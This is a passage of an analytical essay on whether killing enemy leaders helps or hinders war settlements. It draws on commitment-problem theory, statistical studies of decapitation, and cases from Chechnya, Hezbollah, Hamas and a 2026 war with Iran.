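Real options analysis has been applied to war, but to other decisions. *Pricing war within a real option framework* (Medina and Nidier, 2003) uses it to analyse war spending, drawing on evidence that links wartime events to the real value of money. Gauthier's *The Risk of War* combines real options with game theory, so that the opponent also makes choices. Two countries share a resource whose value changes at random. One may seize it first, the other may go to war to get it back, and Gauthier derives how each should randomise between its options. This improves on the strike example, in which B's leader makes no choices. But the uncertainty in Gauthier's model is about the resource's value, whereas A's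 staff is unsure what its own government will want.

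## The case for closing options on purpose

In the strike example, A's staff assumed that a living leader who could deliver a settlement would be worth 20. Strategists who favour decisive victory dispute that figure. In their view, a settlement with an enemy who can recover only pauses the fighting, and a government that keeps its options open gives the enemy time to prepare. They would rather remove the enemy's ability to fight again, even if they lose the chance to negotiate.

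### A promise that will not outlast the enemy's recovery

The theoretical basis for this view is the commitment problem, which Fearon derived without assuming that either side is greedy or mistaken about the other. Suppose the disputed province yields benefits worth 1 in this decade and 1 in the next. B's army is in retreat, and A would win a fight to the finish with probability 0.9. The winner keeps the province for both decades, and each side loses a tenth of the value still at stake by fighting, which is now 0.2. War is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to A and 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 to B.

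Peace looks easy to arrange, because both sides would do better by dividing the province than by fighting. If A took 85 percent of it in both decades, A would get a total of 1.7 and B would get 0.3.

But B will rebuild its army. In the second decade it would win a new war with probability 0.6, so that war would be worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B, more than the 0.15 it gets under the agreement. B will then demand at least 0.5, which leaves A at most 0.5. Even if B gave up the whole province for the first decade, A would get no more than 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from peace. Fighting now is worth 1.6 to A, so A fights, although both sides would have preferred the 85 percent deal if B could commit to keeping it.

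Under the general condition in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), such breakdowns require a shift in power larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the amount B can secure by force rises from 0 to 0.5, while peace saves the two sides only 0.4. If B recovered slowly enough, the two governments could adjust the terms in small steps, and neither would have a reason to fight.

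Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. German leaders had this fear in 1914 as Russia's army grew. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

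Powell's analysis also weakens the case for waiting to learn more. Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, and this made war more likely because the government learned that it was unwilling to make the concessions that would satisfy him. And if a state has to keep a large army on its border indefinitely to deter an enemy, one war that removes the threat may cost less.

A might not need to destroy B's state. If a treaty limited B's army, or gave A the mountain passes, so that B's later chance of winning was no more than 0.5, B would settle for 0.4 in the second decade. A could then get 1.6 from peace, the same as from war. The calculation also assumes that victory lasts. If a beaten B had more than about a one-in-nine chance of retaking the province in the second decade, A would do better with the best deal B could credibly offer.

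### Absolute victory and the demand of 1943

The political scientist Dan Reiter applied this reasoning to past wars in *How Wars End* (2009). In an account of the book for Rorotoko, Reiter argues that governments sometimes fight on despite mounting costs and poor odds because they expect the enemy to break any settlement. Total victory lets them annex the enemy, occupy it or replace its regime. In late May 1940, with France falling, Lord Halifax urged Winston Churchill to explore terms with Germany. Churchill refused because he expected Hitler to demand the British navy and colonies, and a settlement on those terms would have left Britain too weak to resist further demands.

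Reiter counts about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 as ending in annexation or an imposed change of regime. Slantchev, in a review of Reiter's book, asks why most wars stay limited if only total victory reliably solves the problem. Reiter answers that a government may lose hope of winning or expect the costs to rise sharply. It may also capture ground that makes another attack harder, or find an outside power to guarantee the peace. Slantchev finds these explanations reasonable but doesn't see why governments have to fight to get such solutions.

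Reiter also warns that a victorious army may face a costly insurgency, as the United States did in Iraq and Afghanistan. He adds that deterrence restrained the Soviet Union for decades without a war, and that an enemy may be less dangerous than it looks, as Iraq was in 2003.

The Allied demand for unconditional surrender is the best-known policy of this kind. President Franklin Roosevelt announced it at Casablanca in January 1943, with Churchill beside him. After 1918, German nationalists had claimed that politicians at home betrayed an undefeated army and that the Allies broke the promises that had persuaded Germany to stop fighting. Roosevelt wanted a defeat that nobody could deny, and he wanted to make no promises that Germans could later accuse the Allies of breaking.

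He also needed to reassure Joseph Stalin, whose army was doing most of the land fighting against Germany. Two months earlier, the Americans had made a deal in North Africa with Admiral François Darlan, a senior figure in the French government that collaborated with Germany. Stalin could reasonably fear a similar deal with a German general. A public refusal to bargain made it harder for any ally to leave the war early and postponed quarrels among the Allies over what to do with Germany.

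The demand for unconditional surrender closed off Germany's options but left the Allies many of their own. Churchill told Parliament in February 1944 that the victors would have a free hand, bound by their consciences and not by any bargain with the Germans. They could decide later whether to divide Germany, punish it or rebuild it.

In his 1999 essay *Give War a Chance*, the strategist Edward Luttwak argued against outsiders stopping other people's wars. War brings peace when one side wins or both are exhausted, he wrote, and an early ceasefire lets them rest and rearm. One of his examples was the Arab–Israeli war of 1948, in which United Nations truces gave the armies time to recruit and re-equip. Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), takes the argument seriously but objects that Luttwak never properly explains what he means by exhaustion or the transforming effects of victory. Without that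 explanation, a mediator cannot tell whether another year of fighting would bring peace or only more deaths.

### Burning one's own bridges

Schelling's separate argument for giving up options concerns a government's own choices, not the enemy's strength. Suppose A's troops hold a riverbank with a bridge behind them. A would lose 2 by retreating and 4 by fighting, so it will retreat if B attacks. B knows this and attacks. If A burns the bridge first, its troops will have to fight if B attacks. B would lose 3 in a battle and nothing by staying away, so it stays away, and A loses nothing either.

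This contradicts Kreps's first condition, that a longer menu is at least as good as a shorter one. The condition fits a person choosing alone, but here B can see A's menu and reacts to it.

A war aim can work like the burned bridge. A president who publicly demands unconditional surrender will find it humiliating to accept less, so the enemy has less reason to hold out for a better offer. But the enemy must learn of the commitment before deciding what to do. If A burns the bridge after B has already attacked, A traps its own army without deterring the attack.

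Governments seem to give up options on purpose much less often than the theory might suggest. Gleditsch, summarising a later book by Reiter, reports essentially no historical cases in which a government won concessions by creating a risk of accidental escalation. Alliance treaties typically leave their members room to stay out of a war. Reiter suggests that leaders recognise such tactics as risky and avoid them. This is good evidence that governments value their freedom of action, but weaker evidence that closing options fails, because few governments have tried it.

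### Chances that pass and restraint that drifts

Supporters of early action also argue that some chances do not come back. The strike example allowed for this by giving a delayed strike a lower value. But officials who have to act within an hour often have thin intelligence. In March 2003 the United States opened its war against Iraq earlier than planned to strike a farm compound near Baghdad where Saddam Hussein was reported to be, but the strike did not kill him.

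A cabinet can reduce the pressure by deciding beforehand whether it wants a particular leader dead, so that only the military question remains when the chance comes. A shift in power that takes years, such as Russia's growth before 1914, leaves more time for debate.

Keeping options open can also become a way to avoid deciding. The standard example is the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. President Lyndon Johnson's civilian advisers wanted to raise the pressure in steps and leave openings for talks, while the military chiefs wanted to attack much harder from the start. Johnson chose gradual pressure and kept close control over the targets. North Vietnam used the time to build air defences, disperse its fuel and move people out of the cities. Each step looked small and seemed to leave the next choice open, but American troop numbers in South Vietnam rose from about 23,000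 at the end of 1964 to more than 500,000 in 1968.

Johnson had reasons for restraint. China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and the guerrillas in the South needed few supplies from the North, so a heavier opening attack might not have stopped them. Much heavier bombing in 1972 preceded the Paris agreement of January 1973, but by then Washington had stopped insisting that North Vietnamese troops leave the South. American forces went home, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. Supporters of decisive victory can fairly cite the agreement as a settlement that failed once the balance of power changed.

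Delay is useful when a government acts on what it learns, and Vietnam does not show otherwise. But Johnson's administration kept postponing the choice between a much larger war and a smaller aim. Setting a date or an event that forces a decision would not guarantee a good one, but it would make repeated postponement harder to mistake for flexibility.

### How long peace lasts after different endings

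If the commitment argument is right, peace should last longer after a decisive defeat than after a bargain. Studies of conflicts between states support this only in part. *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (Quackenbush and Venteicher, 2008) measured how long peace lasted after 2,973 militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, including threats and shows of force as well as wars. It separated a dispute's outcome, such as victory or stalemate, from its settlement, which could be imposed or negotiated. Peace lasted longest after imposed settlements, while the type of outcome had no significant effect. Winning therefore seems to help when the winner also dictates terms, which is easier if the loser still has a government to receive them.

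Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires forced by third parties failed more often, while those that followed consistent battle results lasted longer. This supports Luttwak, but Pechenkina (2020) qualifies it in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, a study of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and economic pressure made no difference in the long run, but military pressure was associated with longer peace. Outsiders willing to use force may therefore help a ceasefire last, even if they interrupt a war.

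Absolute defeat appears to change whom the loser fights. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) finds that states that suffered absolute defeats, including imposed regime change, were less likely to fight again than states that suffered limited ones, and that their later disputes tended to involve countries other than the victor. The article's theory predicts that these states will become more likely to fight again as they recover. According to *Victory without peace*, conquest frequently brings peace on the victor's terms but sometimes marks the start of a guerrilla war.

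The most detailed figures are on civil wars. Toft listed 137 civil wars from 1940 to 2007 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and checked whether those that ended by 2000 later restarted.

| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that restarted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

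A new war followed 12 percent of all victories and 22 percent of negotiated settlements. Toft then adjusted for the death toll, the intensity of the fighting, and whether the war was about territory or identity. Compared with all other endings, victory lowered the chance of a new war by 24 percentage points, and a negotiated settlement raised it by 27.

These estimates depend on very few failures. If two of the five broken settlements had held, the rate for settlements would have been 13 percent, about the same as for victories. When Toft controlled for prewar national income, the effect of negotiated settlements was no longer statistically significant, although income figures were missing for more than half the cases. *Why Peace endures* (2017) studied 205 periods of peace since 1990 and also found that settlements broke down more often than victories. Caplan and Hoeffler called this only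 "some indication" because their statistical analysis did not explain well why peace lasts.

Toft's results also complicate the explanation that victory makes peace last by destroying the loser's ability to fight. A government that crushes a rebellion destroys the rebels' army, yet government victories were not significantly more stable than other endings. Rebel victories accounted for most of victory's advantage in stability, and Toft points out that the "give war a chance" argument cannot explain why.

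All these comparisons face a selection problem, because wars that end in victory differ from wars that end in settlement before anyone chooses an ending. A side weak enough to be crushed may be too weak to start another war, whatever the terms, and governments often negotiate because they cannot win. In Toft's data, wars that ended in settlement lasted 173 months on average, while those that ended in victory lasted 66. Toft found that adjusting for duration did not change the main results. Pechenkina matched similar ceasefires with and without outside pressure and got the same results, but neither method can account for differences that nobody has measured.

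A government that seeks victory may also fail to achieve it. Suppose it could settle now or fight on with an even chance of victory or stalemate. At Toft's rates of renewed war, 12 percent after victory and 31 percent after stalemate, fighting on carries a risk of about 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 31 = 21.5 percent. That is almost the same as the risk after a settlement, but the government would have to fight the rest of the war first.

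### Israel's reasons for killing Iran's leaders

Israel's campaign against the Iranian leadership in 2026 is the clearest current use of the argument. It began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Collinson reports in *How Israel killing leaders in Iran could complicate Trump’s search* that Israel has compared killing Iran's leaders to cutting off the head of an octopus. Israel presents the attacks as self-defence against a terrorist state led by commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime.

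Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a further reason when he announced Larijani's death in March. He said Israel was weakening the regime to give the Iranian people "an opportunity to remove it", but warned that this would be neither quick nor easy. In Fearon's terms, the current regime cannot credibly promise peace because Israel expects it to rebuild its missiles and resume the conflict, so Israel wants a different one.

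Doran (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Strategy of Decapitation*, set out a supporter's case on the day the strikes began. The aim was to end Iran's missile and nuclear programmes, its support for armed groups abroad and its repression at home, without making the United States responsible for governing the country. Doran wrote that the attackers were hitting the Guards but sparing the regular army, hoping its officers might stabilise Iran and negotiate, so even this plan to kill the top leader depended on others surviving to make peace.

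Doran cited NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 as his precedent, although he cautioned that Iran was a harder opponent. The precedent is awkward because President Slobodan Milošević was alive and in office to accept terms that June, and he did not fall from power until October 2000.

A critic can accept the commitment problem and still object to killing the leader, because closing the enemy's options is different from closing one's own. Destroying B's missile factories limits its ability to return to war but leaves its government able to sign a peace. If A vows never to negotiate, it limits its own choices while B's factories keep running. Killing a leader who directs the war and could also end it may both weaken B's ability to fight and leave A without someone who could agree to peace.

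The commitment argument justifies killing B's leader only if doing so weakens B's ability or desire to fight again. In the two-decade example, A's problem was B's future army. If a successor would rebuild that army just as quickly, the strike doesn't reduce the danger, and it removes someone A could have negotiated with. The strike might make a later war less likely if the rebuilding depended on the leader's personal authority.

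Netanyahu's reasoning depends on the regime falling or changing course after its leaders die. Collinson cites reports that Iran's leaders had passed authority to subordinates before the war, in case they became targets. President Donald Trump told ABC News that the attack had "knocked out most of the candidates" Washington had in mind to lead Iran next.

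## Does killing leaders make wars harder to settle? Evidence before 2026

Schelling's argument implies that killing an enemy's leaders makes a settlement harder to reach, while the commitment argument implies that it can help end the war by weakening the enemy. Researchers have studied hundreds of these killings, mostly of rebel and terrorist leaders. Most of these researchers measured whether the fighting stopped or the group survived, which is better evidence about the enemy's strength than about the prospects for a settlement.

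### Comparing hits with near misses

In 2009, the political scientist Jenna Jordan compared terrorist groups that lost a leader with groups that did not, using 298 incidents from 1945 to 2004. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports that 53 percent of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70 percent of the others. University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports her conclusion that killing or arresting leaders often makes a group last longer.

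But those percentages could differ even if the killings had no effect. Suppose 50 groups collapse on their own within two years, 50 others last for decades, and a government needs five years to find a leader. It will kill only leaders of the long-lived groups, so losing a leader will seem to help a group survive. If governments instead target leaders mainly when they are already winning, the killings will look more effective than they are.

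*Hit or Miss?*, a 2007 paper by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (published in a journal in 2009), avoids much of this problem by comparing successful assassinations with failed ones. In 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. Bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train. The weather had nothing to do with the strength of his regime. If such luck decides which leaders survive, the countries where assassins failed show what would have happened in the others if their leaders had lived.

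Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison used the 251 cases in which the attacker fired a gun or set off a bomb. They checked whether countries whose leaders died had differed beforehand from those whose leaders survived. Of eight characteristics, including democracy, war and the leader's age, only population differed significantly.

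The effect of killing a leader depended on the size of the war. In conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, killing the leader made escalation 33 percentage points more likely than a failed attempt did. In larger wars it made continued fighting 25 points less likely. Both results are weak, because each was borderline on one statistical test and missed the usual thresholds on another. The effect on large wars was also not significant when Jones and Olken looked only at the years after 1945. Killing a leader had no detectable effect on whether new wars began. The clearest result was that a move to democracy was 13 points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after one survived an attempt.

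### Rebels and terrorist groups

The political scientist Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), applied the same method to guerrilla wars. He identified 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of those attempts succeeded. In years when an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. After adjusting for the region and the method of attack, Johnston also found fewer insurgent attacks and fewer deaths when attempts succeeded.

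A government deciding whether to strike has to allow for failure, since 39 percent of the attempts in Johnston's study succeeded. If a success raises the chance of ending the war that year by 27 percentage points and a failure does no harm, ordering an attempt raises that chance by about 10.5 points (0.39 × 27). Johnston found no significant harm from failed attempts, but he had to test this by comparing years with and without attempts, and governments do not choose those years at random.

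Timing is also a problem because Johnston counted wars that ended in the same year as the attempt. A leader whose forces are collapsing may be both easier to kill and about to lose anyway. Sri Lanka's army killed Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, in May 2009 after trapping his last fighters on a strip of coast. Johnston's list of successful removals includes his death. Cases like this can make a killing look like the cause of a victory that was already certain.

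Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), studied how long 207 terrorist groups lasted between 1970 and 2008. Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than groups that did not, depending on how long he assumed the effect persisted. The effect was strongest against new groups, about half as strong once a group was ten years old, and may have vanished by twenty. Price's model compares groups of the same age, which removes the bias in favour of long-lived groups, but it does not explain why governments reached some leaders and not others.

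Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that only about 30 percent of the groups in Price's study ended within two years of losing a leader. If a group declines ten years later, something else may be responsible. Jordan also argued that near misses cannot show whether a government would have done better to leave a leader alone, and that some groups counted as misses may have lost leaders on other occasions.

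Jordan then assembled a much larger set of 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016. *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan's 2019 book, reports that losing leaders had no significant effect on a group's survival, and that activity increased among the most active groups. These findings may differ from Price's and Johnston's partly because Price and Johnston counted only top leaders, while Jordan also counted the layer below. According to a review by NDU Press (2023), Jordan's own figures show that terrorist activity fell more after the loss of a top leader than after losses in that second layer.

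### What counts as an ending

Michael Tiernay's *Killing Kony* (2015) reports that civil wars are 398 percent more likely to end, or about five times as likely, after a rebel leader is captured or killed. A 5 percent chance of ending in a given year would become about 25 percent. But a war can end because the rebels signed an agreement or because they scattered, and most of these studies did not separate the two.

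| Study | What the researchers counted | How they would count a peace agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | Battle deaths above or below a threshold | As an ended war, if the killing fell far enough |
| Johnston | Violence below a threshold, and endings on terms that favoured the government | As an ended war, and as a victory only if the terms favoured the government |
| Price | Two years without a violent attack | As the death of the group |
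| Tiernay | The end of a civil war | As an ended war |

In Price's data, the Salvadoran rebel coalition FMLN "dies" in 1991, when it made peace with the government. A government that wanted to negotiate would regard that as a diplomatic success.

*Lasting peace or temporary calm?* comes closest to answering the question about settlements. It finds that wars in which the rebels lose a leader tend to end through inactivity, without an outright government victory, and are just as likely to start again. Peace Science Digest's summary of the research reports no meaningful relationship between losing a leader and reaching a negotiated settlement. This counts against a strong version of Schelling's prediction, in which killing a leader usually prevents an agreement, and gives little support to the claim that such killings push the enemy to negotiate. The study could have missed a smaller effect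 in either direction, because detecting one requires many settlements and they are uncommon.

In *Leadership decapitation in civil war* (2025), Ulaş Erdoğdu criticises the field for concentrating on what a group can still do militarily and neglecting its negotiations with the state. He also distinguishes arrest from killing. Johnston's results appear to favour killing, which raised the chance of ending the war by about 38 percentage points, while capture had almost no effect. But a captured leader can still negotiate. Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), in 1999. In February 2025 he called from prison for the group to disband, and in May it announced that it would. By the usual measures his capture had been a modest success for 26 years, but it also preserved the option of negotiating with him, which killing him would have removed.

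### Successors and their authority

Whether killing a leader leaves nobody to negotiate with depends on who takes over. Jordan (2014) argues in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that groups with a bureaucracy and community support survive the loss of a leader more easily. Older and larger groups also tend to have clear rules for choosing a successor. So the groups that are hardest to destroy by killing their leaders can often still negotiate afterwards, while groups that collapse may leave scattered fighters who obey nobody, and no one to sign an agreement.

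*Conflict negotiations and rebel leader selection* supports the point about rules. New rebel leaders chosen by a local process, such as an election, reached negotiations faster than those who took power in other ways. Governments appear to see an election as a sign that the group will hold together and keep an agreement.

A new leader may also be freer to compromise. Tiernay found that civil wars were less likely to end while a rebel group's founder was still in charge. Angola's army killed Jonas Savimbi, the founder of the rebel movement UNITA, in February 2002, and UNITA's surviving generals signed a ceasefire six weeks later. Savimbi had led the movement for more than 35 years and had gone back to war after losing an election in 1992. His death removed an obstacle to peace, and the generals could enforce the ceasefire because their soldiers still obeyed them.

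Killing a leader who was holding others back can instead increase violence. The political scientist Max Abrahms, quoted in Newswav's *Israel has killed 2 Hamas military leaders this month*, says that data from Afghanistan, Pakistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories show violence against civilians rising sharply after targeted killings. In wars with many armed groups, fighters may also move to another group. *Leadership Transitions and Rebel Group Violence*, which compares successful and failed attempts to kill leaders in Syria, finds that killing a senior leader reduced that group's violence but not the overall violence of the war, and suggests such defections as an explanation. An attacker could therefore weaken a possible negotiating partner without bringing the war closer to an end.

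### Two Chechen presidents

Russia killed two Chechen separatist leaders nine years apart, and both appear on Johnston's list of successful removals. Dzhokhar Dudayev died in April 1996, when a Russian missile hit him while he was using a satellite phone. His vice-president, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, took over at once. President Boris Yeltsin had refused to meet Dudayev, but five weeks after the killing he received Yandarbiyev in Moscow and agreed to a truce, which soon broke down.

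In August Chechen fighters retook most of the capital, Grozny. Their chief of staff, Aslan Maskhadov, then signed the Khasavyurt accord with Yeltsin's security chief, Alexander Lebed. Russian troops left Chechnya, and the two sides postponed deciding its status until the end of 2001.

This accord was still possible after Dudayev's death because his side had a recognised successor and a commander whom the fighters obeyed. His death may have made the first meeting easier for Yeltsin, but Russia signed after a defeat in Grozny, so the killing was probably not the main cause of the accord. The accord did not last. Maskhadov won the presidency in January 1997 but could not control rival commanders. One of them, Shamil Basayev, led a raid into neighbouring Dagestan in 1999, and a second war followed.

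Russian forces killed Maskhadov in March 2005, weeks after he had declared a unilateral ceasefire and offered talks. His successor, a little-known cleric called Abdul-Halim Sadulayev, held the post for 15 months before Russian and allied Chechen forces killed him too. The next leader, Doku Umarov, gave up the goal of an independent Chechnya in 2007 and proclaimed an Islamic emirate across the North Caucasus, which left Moscow very little to negotiate about.

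Maskhadov's death removed an elected leader who still wanted a political settlement, but it is doubtful that he could have enforced one. In 2004 Basayev had organised the seizure of a school in Beslan, which Maskhadov condemned. Moscow also did not want to deal with Maskhadov, since it was building a loyal Chechen government under the Kadyrov family. The fighting gradually faded, and Russia declared its operation over in 2009. A later Russian government that wanted an agreement with the separatists would have found nobody suitable to negotiate with, but none has wanted one so far.

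### Hezbollah after Nasrallah

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Iran, began firing into northern Israel in October 2023. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said it would stop only when the war in Gaza did. Israel killed Nasrallah in Beirut on 27 September 2024, and a week later killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor. Hezbollah chose Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, to succeed him at the end of October. A ceasefire began on 27 November, although the war in Gaza continued.

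Of the recent cases, this one most strongly supports the argument for such strikes. Hezbollah gave up its main condition within two months of losing Nasrallah, and Qassem made his fighters comply. They held their fire almost completely through 2025, even though Israel kept troops at five points in southern Lebanon and continued to bomb. But Qassem refused to disarm the movement.

Nasrallah's death was only one of Hezbollah's losses that autumn. Israel also blew up thousands of its pagers, killed much of its military command and invaded southern Lebanon. Lebanon's foreign minister, Abdallah Bou Habib, said Nasrallah had agreed to a 21-day truce shortly before he died, but American officials said they had not heard of this. If Bou Habib was right, killing Nasrallah may have delayed a pause in the fighting, though it could still have led to better terms for Israel.

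Hezbollah also still had a negotiator after losing two leaders in a week, because Israel did not target him. Nabih Berri, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament and a long-standing ally of Hezbollah, negotiated on its behalf with an American envoy, and the Lebanese government accepted the agreement.

### Hamas and the strike in Doha

Hamas divided its authority in a similar way. Ismail Haniyeh, the head of its political bureau, conducted ceasefire talks from Qatar, while Yahya Sinwar led the organisation inside Gaza, where its fighters held the Israeli hostages. A bomb killed Haniyeh in Tehran in July 2024, and Israel later took responsibility. Qatar's prime minister asked how mediation could succeed when one party killed the other's negotiator.

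Hamas replaced Haniyeh with Sinwar, who now had both the formal authority to agree to terms and the power to enforce them in Gaza. But he was in hiding, hard to reach, and by most accounts less willing to compromise than Haniyeh. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 after coming across him by chance. A leadership council then took charge, with Khalil al-Hayya as chief negotiator, while Sinwar's brother Mohammed and later Izz al-Din Haddad commanded the fighters in Gaza.

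Hamas's leadership council reached a ceasefire in January 2025, three months after Sinwar's death. The terms closely followed a proposal Joe Biden had announced in May 2024, before Israel killed either man. This suggests the killings did little to change what Hamas would accept, although Hamas had also lost many fighters, and both sides had delayed the talks with new demands. Hamas carried out the first exchange of hostages for prisoners, so its members in Gaza evidently obeyed the council. Israel resumed the war in March.

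On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas's negotiators were discussing an American proposal. The strike killed a Qatari officer and five Hamas members, including the son of the lead negotiator, Khalil al-Hayya, but missed the senior negotiators. A month later al-Hayya's team agreed to a ceasefire, and on 13 October Hamas released all 20 living hostages.

The Doha strike was a near miss of the kind Johnston used for comparison, but his data could not capture its effect on the mediators. It angered Qatar, an American ally that hosted the talks. President Donald Trump had Netanyahu apologise to Qatar's prime minister and then pressed both sides to accept his plan. The failed strike may therefore have helped bring about the settlement by spurring the mediators to act. If it had killed al-Hayya, Qatar might have been just as angry, but Hamas would have needed another negotiator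 whom the commanders in Gaza trusted.

The October agreement also left Hamas's disarmament unresolved, and Israel kept killing Hamas's military leaders in 2026. The men who replaced leaders killed earlier had shown that they could return hostages on schedule. Persuading fighters to hand over their weapons takes more authority than that, and each further killing leaves a new commander less time to build it.

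### From armed groups to states

These findings may apply less well to states. Price explains his results by arguing that terrorist groups find it unusually hard to replace a leader because they are violent and secret and depend on shared beliefs. A state usually has a constitution, a line of succession and ministries that keep working, so losing one person should do less damage to its ability to fight, and it should name a successor sooner. The political scientist Robert Pape, whom Johnston quotes, concluded in 1996 that targeting enemy leaders "has never been effective" as a way to coerce another state.

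The best statistics on national leaders come from Jones and Olken, but their cases differ from a wartime air strike. Lone attackers carried out 59 percent of the attempts. When a lone gunman kills a president, the country's leaders need not fear that the successor will be the next target, or explain why they are negotiating with the killer. Jones and Olken also study one leader at a time. Israel killed Safieddine within a week of killing Nasrallah, and a campaign against a government may hit much of the cabinet in one night.

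Suruchi Rajan (2026), in *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime*, argues that regimes with strong institutions, united elites and nationalist support often survive an assassination. A surviving regime may still lack a leader who can negotiate a settlement. Authority over the army may pass to one person and authority over foreign policy to another, as happened in Hamas. Ala Alrababah and Livio Di Lonardo, in *Striking the Top Without Invading*, describe Iran as having several autonomous centres of power, so a successor there would need the agreement of more than one of them.

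States also have fewer ways to stop fighting without an agreement. Guerrillas can hide their weapons and go home, which is how many of the civil wars in these studies ended after a leader's death. A government with missiles, a coastline and a standing army cannot do this, so an attacker unwilling to conquer the country will still need someone to negotiate with.

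## The killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 and the search for someone to negotiate with

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran by killing its supreme leader. Within weeks, the US government was looking for an Iranian who could end the war. Several were willing to talk, and the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement in June. But in October, the American president and vice-president both said they did not know who made decisions in Tehran.

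### Four endings in four weeks

The war interrupted negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. In late February President Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, met Iranian officials in Geneva. According to Newsday (2026), the envoys told Trump that an agreement like President Barack Obama's 2015 deal was possible but would take months, and that the Iranians were not willing to accept terms that would satisfy the United States. The attack began on 28 February, and an Israeli strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei and other senior officials. As supreme leader, Khamenei had the final say on war and peace.

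American aims then changed quickly. Trump first called on Iranians to take over their government. On 3 March he suggested that "someone from within" the regime might be the best person to run the country, but added that "most of the people we had in mind are dead." He thought a second group might be dead too. On 6 March he demanded unconditional surrender, and by 23 March he was describing talks with a senior Iranian about a deal. The opening strikes may have suited a popular uprising, but they made the other three outcomes harder to achieve, since each required a surviving official to take power, surrender or negotiate. Trump never named the possible rulers he referred to on 3 March, so nobody can check whether any of them would have taken the job or kept it.

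Iran replaced Khamenei soon after the war began. Axios' *Who are the key figures in Iran's leadership as U.S. seeks negotiations* (2026) reports that his son Mojtaba got the post largely because of his ties to the Revolutionary Guards, who promised to obey him. But the strike that killed his father had also injured Mojtaba, and by late March the intelligence agencies watching him had seen no sign that he was directing the war.

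Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, on 17 March. Many observers thought he had been running the civilian side of the state. An Israeli air strike also killed Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister. Both men were involved in negotiations with the United States when they died, according to a July New York Times account carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. officials believed Israel was plotting to kill Iranian negotiators* (2026).

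### Two names come off the list

In late March, Israel's target list still included two men who could talk to Washington. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, had led the nuclear talks before the war. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, was a former Revolutionary Guards general and a close associate of Mojtaba Khamenei.

Pakistan, which was carrying messages between Washington and Tehran, asked the Americans to protect Araghchi and Ghalibaf. A Pakistani source told Reuters that Israel had the men's coordinates, and that Pakistan had warned Washington that if they were killed too, "there is no one else to talk to." Washington then asked Israel to hold back, according to Arab News' *Israel took Iran’s Araqchi, Qalibaf off hit list on Pakistan request* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that Israel had spared the men for up to four or five days,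 and did not mention Pakistan. As a mediator, Pakistan had reasons to exaggerate its role, but an American official and a Middle Eastern official later told The New York Times that Washington had learned that at least Ghalibaf was on an Israeli list and had asked Israel to refrain.

The earlier strike example supports a delay like this pause of a few days. Israel could still kill both men later, while Washington found out whether they would negotiate. They did, and both met Vice-President JD Vance in Switzerland in June.

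This kind of planning played no part in Ghalibaf's survival until March. Iranian officials say that Israel nearly killed him in June 2025 and again in 2026, when it struck a secret meeting in a bunker under a mountain, and that rescuers pulled him from the rubble both times. He then became Iran's chief negotiator for the June agreement. If either strike had killed him, Washington would have lost him before it knew it would need him for negotiations, although Iran might have sent somebody else.

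A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, 39 days after the first strikes. Vance met Ghalibaf and Araghchi in Islamabad on 11 April and left the next day without an agreement. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports, and on 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

On 17 June, or 18 June by Iranian and Chinese accounts, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and Washington waived sanctions so that Iran could immediately sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The memorandum was also meant to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and gave the two sides 60 days to settle the nuclear question and the removal of sanctions. On 8 July, after attacks by both sides, fighting resumed at a lower intensity than in March. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final agreement.

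### One ally's negotiator, the other ally's target

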